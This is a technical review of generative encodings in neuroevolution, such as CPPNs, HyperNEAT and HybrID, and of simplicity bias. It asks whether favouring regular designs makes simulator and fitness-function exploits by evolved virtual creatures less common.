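| Alternating: 1010101010101010 | 0 of 8 | 15 of 15 | 12 |
| Two blocks: 1111111100000000 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 15 | 12 |
| Mirrored: 1101000110001011 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 15 | 24 |
| Irregular: 1101000101110010 | 2 of 8 | 9 of 15 | 26 |

The first two rows are equally compressible, although one changes at every step and the other only once. The mirrored row is symmetric but scores almost as badly as the irregular one, because the method only detects sequences that repeat in the same direction. A person could describe the mirrored row by listing eight cells and adding "then mirror them".

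The choice of measure can therefore change the result of an experiment. This compression score alone may show hardly any regularity bias in an encoding that mirrors its phenotypes. A score for mirror symmetry would miss the bias of an encoding that repeats the same leg along one side. A compressor must also read a two-dimensional body in some order, so rotating the body can change its score. And a short program can generate some patterns, such as the digits of π, that a compressor cannot distinguish from random ones.

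CPPNs can favour several of these properties at once. The Gaussian in the earlier HyperNEAT example produced a weight pattern that is both symmetric and smooth, so if such a network does well, either property could be the reason.

### Modularity

A network is modular if it divides into groups of neurons with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Modularity is different from regularity. A network in which every neuron connects to every other with the same weight is as regular as possible but not modular at all, while a network made of two randomly wired groups with no connections between them is modular but irregular.

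Verbancsics and Stanley tested whether HyperNEAT could produce modular networks, after an earlier study by Clune and colleagues found that it struggled to. Their networks had two outputs and eight inputs, four for a left "retina" and four for a right one. Each output had to indicate whether the pattern on its side was valid. Neither answer depends on the other side, so the task suits a network with two separate halves.

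Standard HyperNEAT leaves out connections weaker than a cutoff. With a low cutoff, 2 of 100 runs produced a network that classified all 256 patterns correctly, and with a high cutoff 12 did. The networks typically had nearly every possible connection. Verbancsics and Stanley then gave the CPPN a second output that determined only whether a connection existed, while the first set its weight. Again 12 runs succeeded, so this change made no difference by itself.

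The success rate rose sharply, to 67%, when they also started the search with CPPNs that favoured connections between nearby neurons. It rose to 91% when only left-right distance counted. In 85% of the runs with the left-right version, the final network had no connections between its two halves. Starting this way biased the search without restricting it, because mutations could later alter the rule for making connections.

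Applying the same preference for short connections to the weights of standard HyperNEAT gave no successes in 100 runs. A fixed rule that made long connections harder to form also gave none. Verbancsics and Stanley's explanation is that a single output had to set the weights and also determine which connections to remove, and it could not do both well.

These results suggest that HyperNEAT's original bias favoured regular weights and did little to promote modularity. The results also depended on the experimenters' knowledge of the problem, because the most successful starting CPPNs favoured separation along the same axis on which the task divides.

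### Why simple phenotypes are common

In general, as with the biomorphs, if a phenotype needs only a few genes, the remaining genes can take any value, so many genomes build it. Dingle and colleagues turned this idea into a limit on how common a phenotype can be.

Suppose one body comes from an eighth of all genomes. At most eight bodies can be that common, so three bits are enough to pick it out from a list of the most common ones. A computer could produce the list by running every genome through the encoding, so the three bits, the encoding's rules and the length of the genome are enough to describe the body. If the rules are short, the description is short too, however complicated the body looks. With such an encoding, a phenotype without a short description cannot be common.

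The formal version is an upper bound:

P(x) ≤ 2^−(aK(x) + b)

K(x) is the description length of phenotype x. In theory it is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, but no general method can compute this, so researchers use an estimate such as the compression score. The numbers a and b depend on the encoding, and a is always positive. As K(x) goes up steadily, the highest possible probability falls exponentially. Dingle and colleagues call this pattern simplicity bias, and they expect it when an encoding meets five conditions:

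- The rule that turns genomes into phenotypes is simple, and stays simple as the phenotypes get larger.
- There are many more genomes than phenotypes.
- There are many possible phenotypes.
- The rule is nonlinear.
- The rule does not produce a large share of phenotypes that look random but have short descriptions, like the digits of π.

The plain direct encoding of the 8 by 8 grid fails the second condition. Each body has exactly one genome, so P(x) is 2^−64 for every body and there is no bias. An encoding that fails the first condition can be strongly biased without favouring regularity. Dingle and colleagues showed this by multiplying strings of 32 bits by a grid of random 1s and −1s, then turning each result into a 0 or 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the others. The random grid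 contained so much arbitrary detail that it determined which outputs were common.

Dingle and colleagues also tested L-systems. They listed every valid grammar with one starting symbol and a rule of up to nine symbols, and recorded the branching shape each one produced. About 3% of the shapes accounted for half of the grammars, and simpler shapes tended to be more common. The constants were a = 0.13 and b = 2.41.

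These constants let us calculate the bound for two trees with 16 segments each. Dingle and colleagues turn a tree into a string by walking along its branches and writing 0 for each step up and 1 for each step down. A bare stem gives sixteen 0s and then sixteen 1s. The Lempel–Ziv method cuts this string into three pieces when reading it in either direction, so its score is 3 × log2(32) = 15. An irregular tree could give the string 00100011010110000100111011011011, which has nine pieces in one direction and eight in the other. The average is 8.5, so the score is 8.5 × 5 = 42.5.

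- Bare stem: P(x) ≤ 2^−(0.13 × 15 + 2.41) = 2^−4.36, or about 1 in 21.
- Irregular tree: P(x) ≤ 2^−(0.13 × 42.5 + 2.41) = 2^−7.94, or about 1 in 245.

The bound for the stem is about 12 times as high. The difference is modest because a is small for these L-systems.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) showed how such a bias affects an evolving population. The phenotypes were flat shapes that assembled from square tiles. The genome specified up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges stuck together. This encoding was generative because a growing shape could use the same kind of tile many times. The fitness function rewarded all shapes made of exactly 16 tiles equally.

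Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population, around 230,000 times their share of all possible shapes, even though selection did not favor them. When Johnston and colleagues sampled 100 million random genomes, the shapes that appeared most often also evolved most often.

### What the bound leaves open

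An upper bound limits only how common a phenotype can be, so a simple phenotype may still be rare. The grid with the switch gene is an extreme case. An empty 8 by 8 grid has a compression score of 6, so with a = 1 and b = 0 the bound on its probability is one in 64. Its real probability is about one in 8.6 billion, the same as for every other symmetric body, however intricate.

Dingle and colleagues expect many phenotypes to fall far below the bound. The bound is a better guide to what a random genome will build, because a random genome is likely to build a common phenotype, which is usually close to the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that phenotypes far below the bound come from unusually simple genomes. Simple genomes are a small minority, which limits the combined frequency of these phenotypes.

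The bound also does not establish that a given encoding is biased toward regular designs. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers have yet to determine which systems show simplicity bias. In addition, the bound assumes that every genome is equally likely, whereas NEAT starts with very small CPPNs and adds nodes slowly. NEAT could therefore propose more regular phenotypes than randomly chosen large CPPNs would produce, but measuring the difference would require sampling from the actual search.

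The bias can sometimes outweigh fitness. Martin and colleagues simulated populations in which mutation could produce two improved biomorphs, one fitter and the other produced more often. For a range of fitness values, the one produced more often took over first. Suppose a population has 100 offspring per generation. A design that appears once in 1,000 mutations will arrive after about 10 generations on average, while one that appears once in a million will take about 10,000. By then the population may have settled on the first design. A fitter design, including an exploit, has an advantage only after it appears.

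### Biases in direct encodings

A direct encoding, such as one that gives each neural network weight its own gene, can also make some behaviours far more common than others, because many different controllers can make a robot behave in much the same way. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet the conditions for simplicity bias even when each weight is set separately.

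In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) evolved controllers for eight small physical robots that had to drive toward a lamp. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors. Its neural network had two inputs: a signal for whether the left sensor detected more light than the right, and a constant 1. Four weights connected these inputs to the wheels. Each weight had its own gene with 16 possible values, so there were 16^4, or 65,536, possible genomes.

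The textbook way for a robot to reach a lamp, based on the work of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, is to turn toward whichever side is brighter. In many of the evolved populations, the robots instead always turned in the same direction and looped their way to the lamp, making wider or tighter curves depending on the light.

Watson and colleagues suggest that looping may occupy a larger part of the search space, but this is one possible reason among others, and they do not report measuring it. Lehman and colleagues later stated more definitely that an extremely large share of genomes produce spinning and only a tiny share produce the textbook solution.

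The network is small enough to check this by counting genomes, assuming each wheel's speed is proportional to its output. In about 70% of the 65,536 genomes, the robot turns in the same direction whichever sensor is brighter. In about 10%, it turns toward the brighter side. If both wheels must also run forward at all times, only 903 genomes (1.4%) produce the textbook behaviour, compared with 2,842 that always turn the same way.

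Constant turning therefore takes up three to seven times as much of the space as turning toward the light, depending on whether the wheels can run backward. This supports the direction of Lehman and colleagues' claim, although many of the constant turners would respond too weakly to the light to reach the lamp reliably.

The space may not be the whole explanation, because looping also seemed to work better. It still worked at high motor speeds, where the hand-designed controller overshot before it could correct its course. The starting point may also have mattered. All the robots began with four weights of zero, and each mutation changed a weight by at most one, so the search covered small weights first. Running the same robots with reproduction unrelated to performance would show how often looping appears without selection.

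## What the bias does on regular and irregular problems

A regularity bias should help a search when good designs are regular and hinder it when they are not. Selection can correct for the bias only if mutation produces some irregular designs. In *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*, Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011) studied this with HyperNEAT, which uses a CPPN to set the weights of a larger network. They used three problems whose regularity they could adjust. Neither they nor the researchers who ran later comparisons counted exploits, so these experiments are evidence only about how each encoding searches.

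Their main control was a direct encoding called FT-NEAT (fixed-topology NEAT). It evolves networks with the same neurons and possible connections as HyperNEAT, and it uses the same methods for crossover and for dividing the population into species, but every weight has its own gene. On the robot problem, Clune and colleagues also ran ordinary NEAT, another direct encoding, which can add hidden neurons as the network evolves.

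### Copying a target network

In the first problem, called target weights, evolution has to copy a given network. The network has nine inputs and nine outputs, each laid out in a 3 by 3 grid, and 81 weights between −3 and 3. The error on one weight can therefore be at most 6. If P is an evolved weight and T is its target, the score is:

proximity = sum of (6 − |P − T|) over all 81 weights

fitness = 2^proximity

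A perfect copy has a proximity of 486, and every reduction of 1 in the total error doubles the fitness.

Clune and colleagues set the regularity by giving a share of the target weights, at random positions, the same value and making the rest independent random numbers. At 100% regularity all 81 targets are the same, so a CPPN only has to output a constant. They tested 11 levels from 0% to 100%, with ten runs at each level. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 1,000 generations.

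FT-NEAT did equally well at every level of regularity. Each of its genes affects one weight, and each weight adds to the score separately, so it makes no difference whether two targets match. HyperNEAT did better the more regular the targets were, especially early in the search. After 100 generations, it was ahead of FT-NEAT wherever at least 60% of the targets shared a value. By the end, FT-NEAT was ahead at every level up to 80%, the two were tied at 90%, and HyperNEAT was ahead only at 100%.

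At the 90% level, HyperNEAT took only a few generations to set every weight to the common value, which was right for about 73 of the 81. It failed to correct the other eight over hundreds more generations. If the random values are spread evenly between −3 and 3, two of them differ by 2 on average, so eight wrong weights add about 16 to the total error. Correcting all eight would multiply fitness by 2^16, or about 65,000, and correcting just one typical weight without changing the others would quadruple it. But a CPPN mutation rarely changes one weight on its own, so selection had almost no such improvements to act on.

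Low levels of regularity didn't help HyperNEAT. Its final results with 10%, 20% or 30% of the targets in common were statistically indistinguishable from its results with none. Clune and colleagues found a similar threshold in the other two problems.

### Mirroring bits

The second problem, bit mirroring, differs from target weights in that the best value for one weight can depend on the others. Each input neuron receives either 1 or −1 at random, and the output neuron assigned to it has to give the same sign. The score is the number of correct outputs over ten sets of random inputs. With 7 by 7 grids, the ideal network has 49 positive connections, one for each input, and its other 2,352 connections are zero. A mutation that creates one of the 49 correct connections may not raise the score, because wrong connections to the same output can outweigh it.

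In the most regular version, each input's assigned output is at the same position in the other grid. HyperNEAT solved this version perfectly in eight of ten runs. Clune and colleagues then made the problem less regular by moving more and more of the assigned outputs to random columns, and after that to random rows. HyperNEAT's scores fell, while FT-NEAT's stayed the same. Keeping outputs in the same column or row as their inputs helped HyperNEAT significantly only when more than half of the outputs were kept there.

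Even so, HyperNEAT beat FT-NEAT on every version of the 7 by 7 problem, including the one where all the assignments were random. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because some regularity remains. Each of the 49 inputs still needs the same pattern of one connection switched on and 48 switched off.

Clune and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the grid size from 8 by 8 down to 3 by 3, which reduces the number of repeats. As the grids shrank, HyperNEAT lost its advantage and then fell behind FT-NEAT. It did somewhat better on the 3 by 3 grid than on the 4 by 4 one, which they could not explain. A task with randomly chosen targets can therefore still favour a generative encoding if most of the solution consists of repeated zeros.

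### Teaching a robot to run

The third problem was to make a simulated four-legged robot run. Each leg has three joints, and a network with 800 connections sets the angle of all 12. The network receives the current joint angles, signals from touch sensors in the lower legs, the tilt of the body, and a sine wave that makes rhythmic movement easier. Each trial lasts up to six seconds, and the score depends on the greatest distance d that the robot reaches:

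fitness = 2^(d²)

Increasing the distance from 2 units to 3 raises the fitness from 16 to 512. A trial ends early if any part of the robot except a lower leg touches the ground. It also ends if the joints change direction more than 960 times, because real motors would break if they vibrated constantly.

Clune and colleagues made this problem less regular by adding faulty joints. A faulty joint adds a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees in either direction to the angle the network outputs, so legs that should move alike need slightly different commands. They ran each encoding 50 times with 0, 1, 4, 8 and 12 faulty joints.

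HyperNEAT beat both direct encodings, NEAT and FT-NEAT, with zero or one faulty joint, but no longer beat both with four. With eight, FT-NEAT did significantly better than HyperNEAT. With all 12 joints faulty, NEAT did significantly better than HyperNEAT, and FT-NEAT's lead over HyperNEAT was just short of significant.

Faulty joints also lowered the scores of the direct encodings, which regularity had not affected in the other two problems. Clune and colleagues think this is partly because mutation gave even these encodings a slight bias toward equal weights. When a mutation pushes a weight past −3 or 3, the program sets it to that limit, so many weights end up with the same extreme value. This helps normal legs move together, but a faulty joint may need a value between the limits.

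### How strongly the encoding shapes the gait

The fitness function rewarded distance, with no term for coordination. Clune and colleagues watched the best robot from each of the 50 runs without faults, and all the HyperNEAT gaits were regular. Most of these robots bounded forward with all four legs in unison, while the others moved three legs together and the fourth in the opposite direction. Most robots from the direct encodings stumbled or cartwheeled, and their legs often worked against each other. A few of the fastest coordinated their legs, so selection favoured coordination under these encodings too, but the search seldom found it.

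HyperNEAT started ahead of the direct encodings because some of its random first-generation networks already produced coordinated leg movements. Clune and colleagues did not see such movements in the direct encodings' random networks.

The regular gaits also lasted longer. Clune and colleagues removed the six-second limit and measured how long the best robots could run before they fell. On average, only the HyperNEAT robots kept going past six seconds. During evolution, a robot that fell near the end of the trial lost little fitness, because it had already covered most of its distance. Clune and colleagues concluded that the real difference between the encodings was larger than the difference in fitness scores.

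The researchers rearranged the neurons to see whether they could influence which regularities appeared. Each leg has its own row of neurons in the network's grid, and the experimenter can assign the legs to the rows in any order. The order doesn't affect the robot's body or the simulated physics, but it does affect what a CPPN produces, because neighbouring rows have similar coordinates and a CPPN can more easily treat them as a group.

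They ran HyperNEAT 50 times with each of four orders. About four in five of the best gaits had all the legs moving together, whatever the order. The order did seem to affect the rest:

- All four gaits in which the left legs moved together and the right legs moved opposite to them came from the order that put legs on the same side next to each other.
- All seven gaits that paired the front legs and the back legs came from the two orders that put those pairs next to each other.
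- In 23 of the 25 gaits with one leg out of step, the odd leg was the one in the last row, whichever leg that was.

The first two counts are small, but the third is hard to attribute to chance. Selection cannot explain it either, because renumbering the legs does not make any gait faster. So when several gaits score well, the encoding can determine which one evolves, even in a detail as arbitrary as which leg moves out of step.

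The encoding also affected how mutations changed fitness. Clune and colleagues compared parents with offspring produced without crossover, in more than a million cases for each method. About 5.8% of HyperNEAT's mutants were more than 20 times as fit as their parent, compared with 0.35% for FT-NEAT and 0.21% for NEAT. The fitness function is so steep that a robot that had travelled 3 units would need to reach only about 3.65 for a twentyfold gain. HyperNEAT also produced more very harmful mutations, as expected if each mutation alters many weights at once.

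### Adding exceptions with a direct encoding

HyperNEAT's bias may have prevented it from producing the exceptions that irregular problems require, or those problems may simply be harder, as the falling scores of the direct encodings on the robot suggest. To separate the two explanations, Clune and colleagues combined the encodings in a method called HybrID (hybridised indirect and direct encoding). HybrID starts with HyperNEAT, and at a chosen generation it copies the weights of each evolved network into an FT-NEAT genome, with one gene per weight, and continues the search from there. If HyperNEAT's bias is part of the problem, the scores should improve after the switch.

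In the target weights problem, HybrID switched encodings at generation 100. Within another 150 generations, it was significantly ahead of HyperNEAT at every level of regularity except 100%, where no exceptions were necessary. In bit mirroring, the two methods did equally well on the regular versions, and HybrID had its largest lead at intermediate levels of regularity. Both did poorly on the most irregular versions, so some of the difficulty there was independent of the bias.

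On the robot, HybrID improved on HyperNEAT by 5% with no faulty joints, 10% with one, 27% with four, 64% with eight and 44% with 12. The gains were statistically significant with four or more faulty joints. HybrID also beat both direct encodings at every number of faulty joints, which suggests that HyperNEAT supplied a starting point that is hard to reach with a direct encoding alone.

Clune and colleagues' drawings of the networks before and after the switch show that the overall pattern from HyperNEAT remained. In one network, the only noticeable change was a single strong connection. HyperNEAT could also produce exceptions, but these usually formed their own pattern, such as a different set of weights for a whole row of neurons. It could give one leg its own rhythm much more easily than change one weight in that leg's controller.

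HybrID has the practical drawback that the experimenter must choose when to switch. Helms and Clune (2017), in *Improving HybrID*, tested two alternatives. Auto-Switch-HybrID changes to the direct encoding when the best score has almost stopped improving. Offset-HybrID uses both encodings throughout:

weight = CPPN output + offset

Each weight has its own offset gene, which starts at zero. If the CPPN outputs 1.5 for every weight and one of them should be −0.5, an offset of −2 corrects it without affecting the others.

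Helms and Clune repeated the target weights problem with 40 runs at each level and 2,000 generations. Across all levels with some irregularity, the median final error was 0.21 for HyperNEAT and 0.02 for the original HybrID. Automatic switching lowered the error slightly further. Offset-HybrID, which makes exceptions easier to produce, improved fastest overall, but it did worse than plain HyperNEAT when all the targets were the same and no exceptions were needed. Helms and Clune think that small mutations in the offset genes drew the search toward a local optimum early on, a solution better than its close neighbours but not the best available.

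They also used compression to measure how regular the final networks were. HyperNEAT's networks shrank by 935 bytes when compressed, compared with 455 for the original HybrID, so the switch had made the networks less regular. In Offset-HybrID, the offsets were slightly more compressible than the CPPN's output, although one might expect the CPPN to supply the regular part of the network and the offsets to supply the exceptions. The two sets of genes had evolved to fit each other, and neither alone showed which parts of the network were regular.

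### How complicated were the regular patterns?

HyperNEAT's successes on regular problems show only that it can find the patterns those problems require. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT*, Van den Berg and Whiteson (2013) looked for the smallest CPPN that could solve each of several standard HyperNEAT benchmark tasks. They found that one hidden node was always enough and that the patterns were trivial. When they changed the tasks to require more complex solutions, HyperNEAT failed on every modified version.

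The most regular version of bit mirroring shows how little a task can demand. If the rows and columns of each 7 by 7 grid have numbers from 1 to 7, this function solves it:

weight = exp(−4 × (7(x1 − x2) + (y1 − y2))²)

The expression inside the square is zero only when the input and the output have the same position, because y1 − y2 can never be as large as 7. In that case the function equals 1. For every other pair, the expression has an absolute value of at least 1, so the weight is at most about 0.02. A CPPN can compute this function with a single Gaussian node and five connections, although the network it describes has 2,401 possible connections.

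Van den Berg and Whiteson connect HyperNEAT's failures to fracture. Kohl (2009), in *Learning in Fractured Problems with Constructive Neural Network Algorithms*, calls a problem fractured if the correct action changes abruptly as the situation changes. For example, a robot might have to turn left when an obstacle is 30 cm away, right at 31 cm and left again at 32 cm. Kohl proposed that fracture explains why evolved neural networks have trouble with strategic decisions. Van den Berg and Whiteson's results suggest that even modest fracture requires quite complex networks, which HyperNEAT has difficulty finding. They consider irregularity an extreme form of fracture, and conclude that HyperNEAT's limitations are more severe than the experiments on irregular problems had indicated.

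Stanley and several colleagues replied that CPPNs can encode fracture, and they are right that a CPPN can represent it. In the target weights problem, for instance, 81 very narrow Gaussians, one for each weight, could in principle reproduce any target. But evolution may not find a solution even if a CPPN can represent it.

Helms and Clune's measurements bear on this distinction, although they weren't meant to settle the dispute. By the end of their target weights runs, HyperNEAT's CPPNs had a median of 86 nodes, about as many as the 81 Gaussians would need, and the genome was no longer a compact description of 81 weights. Yet HyperNEAT's median error was about nine times that of HybrID. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been finding a suitable CPPN, which supports van den Berg and Whiteson's practical conclusion without contradicting Stanley's point about representation. Offset-HybrID's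 CPPNs had a median of only 24 nodes, so much of the growth in HyperNEAT's CPPNs probably came from evolving exceptions.

How a CPPN was produced also affects what its mutations do. On the website Picbreeder, people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, and each picture is generated by a CPPN. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how NEAT can build on regularities in earlier CPPNs and preserve them while adding new structure. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers have also used gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, to make CPPNs reproduce pictures from the site. These CPPNs matched the original pictures but were disorganised internally, and small changes to their weights altered the pictures incoherently. Two CPPNs can therefore draw the same regular picture but produce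 very different variations when mutated. A bias toward regular designs depends on the type of search as well as on the rule that builds the phenotype.

*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) still lists difficulty with fracture as a weakness of HyperNEAT, along with poor results on some large problems such as Atari games, but it relies on earlier studies and adds no new test. It is less clear whether other generative encodings struggle with fracture, because these experiments all used CPPNs. L-systems and Sims' graphs may have trouble with different patterns.

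### When the genome is no shorter

HyperNEAT's genomes usually contain far fewer numbers than the networks they describe, but in Saad Saoud's comparison of controllers, all three encodings turned 34 genes into 34 controller settings. The direct encoding used the genes as the settings. The static generative encoding passed them through a fixed formula that mixed and reused them. The developmental encoding used them as the starting state of a small system whose parts influenced their neighbours over many steps, and the system's final state became the controller. The developmental encoding needed about 3,072 arithmetic operations per controller, compared with 256 for the static encoding and none for the direct encoding.

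The score rewarded distance and recovery from disturbances, and penalised energy use and instability. The developmental encoding had a median final score of 1.475, between the static encoding's 1.270 and the direct encoding's 1.610. It did not differ statistically significantly from the direct encoding (p = 0.213), so the experiment does not establish that growth helped or harmed the final result.

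Growth did make the controllers more varied. Saad Saoud measured how far apart the controllers in a final population were, and the median was 2.034 with the direct encoding and 3.079 with the developmental one. Mutants of a single evolved controller were also more varied with the developmental encoding, but fewer of them worked, as the earlier figures of 91% and 65% showed.

Crossover was even more damaging. A child typically scored 0.161 less than its parents' average under the direct encoding and 0.766 less under the developmental encoding. Under the direct encoding, 99.7% of children still worked, compared with 76.3% under the developmental encoding. Genes that work well together in one parent can have quite different effects after growth if half of them are replaced with genes from another parent.

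This seems to conflict with Clune and colleagues' finding that HyperNEAT produced more highly beneficial mutations than its direct controls. But their robot had four similar legs, and a CPPN mutation could improve all four at once. Saad Saoud's generative encodings did not shorten the genome, and he did not measure whether their controllers were more regular than the directly encoded ones. His benchmark also has a single author, uses one simulated body, and evolves only the controller. It is better evidence about the harm caused by low locality than about regularity bias, because an encoding can reuse its genes, and disrupt inheritance by doing so, without giving the search a pattern that suits the problem.

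## Whether generative encodings make exploits rarer

The argument that a regularity bias protects against exploits has three premises:

1. Generative encodings mostly propose regular phenotypes.
2. Exploits are mostly irregular.
3. Selection does not overcome the encoding's bias within the number of trials an experimenter can afford.

If all three are true, a search with a generative encoding will rarely find an exploit, even when the simulator or fitness function has serious flaws.

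There is good evidence that generative encodings mostly produce regular phenotypes. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), for example, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots on a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. Each cell was empty or held one of four materials: two kinds of muscle that expanded and contracted at opposite times, and a soft and a stiff support material. With a CPPN, the materials formed large patches, like tissues in an animal. With a direct encoding that gave every cell five genes of its own, the materials looked randomly mixed, even after 1,000 generations. Some of the walkers that Sims evolved with his graph encoding were exceptions, and rocked themselves forward by wagging a single appendage.

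A generative encoding reduces the share of exploits among high-scoring designs only if exploits are more irregular than sound designs with similar scores. It isn't enough for exploits to be mostly irregular. Suppose the encoding makes irregular designs 100 times rarer. If sound designs are just as irregular as exploits, both become 100 times rarer, and the share of exploits stays the same.

### An exploit that depends on eight limbs

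Suppose a simulated creature has eight limbs, and each limb has a setting with ten possible values, such as the resting angle of its joint. A simulator error gives the creature free energy if all eight limbs have one particular value. Under a direct encoding with one gene per limb, a random genome has a (1/10)^8 chance of producing this creature, or 1 in 100 million. Under a generative encoding that uses a single gene for all eight limbs, the chance is 1 in 10.

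Now suppose the error occurs only if exactly one limb has the odd value, perhaps because the creature has to tip to one side. Under the direct encoding, the chance is 8 × 1/10 × (9/10)^7, or about 38%. A generative encoding with only the shared gene cannot produce this creature. Most generative encodings allow exceptions, so let one genome in 1,000 carry an extra gene that gives one limb its own random value. The chance is then 9/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or about 1 in 11,000.

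Whether an exploit appears also depends on how many creatures are tested. Sims typically used a population of 300, replaced four-fifths of it each generation and stopped after 50 to 100 generations, so the longer runs tested about 24,000 creatures. The table shows the chance that at least one of 24,000 random genomes would produce the exploit.

| Exploit and encoding | Chance per genome | Chance in 24,000 genomes |
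|---|---|---|
| All eight limbs odd, direct | 1 in 100 million | 0.02% |
| All eight limbs odd, generative | 1 in 10 | Almost 100% |
| One limb odd, direct | 38% | Almost 100% |
| One limb odd, generative | 1 in 11,000 | 88% |

In the last row, the exploit is more than 4,000 times rarer under the generative encoding than under the direct one, but most runs would still find it. A bias prevents an exploit only if it lowers the chance that a genome produces the exploit to well below 1 in N, where N is the number of genomes tested in a run.

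These figures hold only if all ten values are equally likely, the genes are independent and every genome is random instead of inherited from a parent. They also depend on the exploit earning nothing until it is complete, which may matter most. If each odd limb instead adds some energy by itself, a search with the direct encoding can collect odd limbs one at a time. If each offspring has one randomly chosen gene reset to a random value, and the search keeps any improvement, making all eight limbs odd takes about 217 offspring on average with the direct encoding and about ten with the shared gene. Both numbers are far below 24,000, so the encoding would barely affect whether the exploit evolved.

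### Exploits in evolved creatures

Lehman and colleagues recount several exploits by early virtual creatures. Sims scored his walkers on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of growing useful limbs, and some somersaulted to travel further. When a rigid pole tips over without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height, so a taller creature scores better. Sims fixed this by running the simulator without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass had stopped sinking, and only then measuring its speed.

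Some of Sims' swimmers moved at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator originally used Euler's method, which treats velocities and forces as constant during each short time step. For a part that swings on a spring, this method multiplies the energy by the following factor at every step:

1 + (ωh)²

Here ω is the speed of the swing in radians per second and h is the length of the time step in seconds. Over ten steps, the part gains about 0.1% in energy if ωh is 0.01, but its energy becomes more than nine times as large if ωh is 0.5. A fast twitch could therefore gain a lot of energy from the error, while a slow paddling motion would gain almost none. The published version of Sims's simulator uses a more accurate method, which estimates its error and adjusts the time step.

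Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a bug in the collision code. If the corners of two of a creature's body parts touched in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. Sims patched this bug too, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims' work with a different simulator, also evolved jumpers. He first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that did not move. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as well as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

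Krcah's change removed the reward for standing still but left a reward for being tall. Measuring the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment, as in one of Sims' scores for jumping, might work better. When the pole-shaped creature turns over, its head is near the ground, so it would get little credit for its raised foot.

The soft robots evolved by Cheney and colleagues moved by a different exploit, which depended on the simulator's time steps. To save computing time, the simulator used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Some robots shrank to only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, which gave the robots extra energy, and they vibrated across the ground. The researchers increased the damping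 at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated.

| Design | Kind of exploit | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Sims' falling walkers | Fitness loophole | Simple: a tall, rigid body |
| Sims' twitching swimmers | Simulator exploit | Simple: small parts that move fast |
| Sims' colliding jumpers | Simulator exploit | More complex: two corners must meet in a certain way |
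| Krcah's towers | Fitness loophole | Simple: a tall body that stays still |
| Krcah's falling poles | Fitness loophole | Simple: a few large blocks on a thin pole |
| Vibrating soft robots | Simulator exploit | Simple: a body of only a few cells |

Sims' creatures all came from his graph encoding, so a generative encoding does not rule out either kind of exploit. The other cases are less certain, because Lehman and colleagues do not say which encodings produced them. Krcah probably used graphs like those of Sims. The vibrating robots came from either CPPNs or the direct encoding that Cheney and colleagues used for comparison. CPPNs seem more likely, because they receive each cell's distance from the centre as an input. A CPPN can therefore confine material to cells near the centre, and a change to one weight can then shrink the whole body.

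### Are exploits irregular?

One reason to expect exploits to be irregular is that almost all possible designs are irregular. On the 8 by 8 grid, only one possible body in 4.3 billion is symmetric, so if exploits were a random sample of these bodies, hardly any would be symmetric.

But exploits depend on particular flaws in the evaluator, so they are not a random sample, and a simple flaw often has a simple design that benefits from it. For example, a rule that links the time step to the number of cells rewards small bodies, and a score that counts the distance covered in a fall rewards tall ones. Lehman and colleagues remark that using a loophole is often functionally simpler for evolution than doing the intended task. A falling tower, for instance, doesn't need legs that work together.

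Some of these exploits would be good solutions to a different task. Auerbach and Bongard (2010) deliberately evolved structures to travel as far as possible under gravity, and used CPPNs because these networks can capture geometric symmetries that suit the task. If regular shapes help when the goal is falling, a bias toward them may also help a search find a falling creature when the goal is walking.

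Komosinski and Rotaru-Varga (2001), in *Comparison of different genotype encodings for simulated 3D agents*, provide similar evidence about tall bodies. They compared a direct encoding with two higher-level ones, which they call recurrent and developmental, on speed, height with active movement and height without it. The direct encoding produced less fit designs. In the task without movement, a tall static body was a good solution, whereas in Krcah's jumping task it was an exploit. This suggests that a generative encoding could make tower exploits more common, although Komosinski and Rotaru-Varga did not test a jumping task.

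Other exploits that Lehman and colleagues collected are even simpler. In one project, researchers used an evolutionary program to repair list-sorting software. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and the evolved version passed by always returning an empty list. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point.

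In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which items were food and which were poison. The researchers presented food and poison alternately, so the best networks ate every other item without telling them apart. These networks had almost no connections. An encoding that favours short descriptions would make such designs easier to find.

The same collection includes irregular designs. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer the structure of rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The search found high-scoring layouts that an expert dismissed as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. Many different layouts can produce similar echoes, and most of them are irregular. An encoding that favoured continuous layers would probably have made the chaotic layouts rarer and still allowed the search to find realistic ones.

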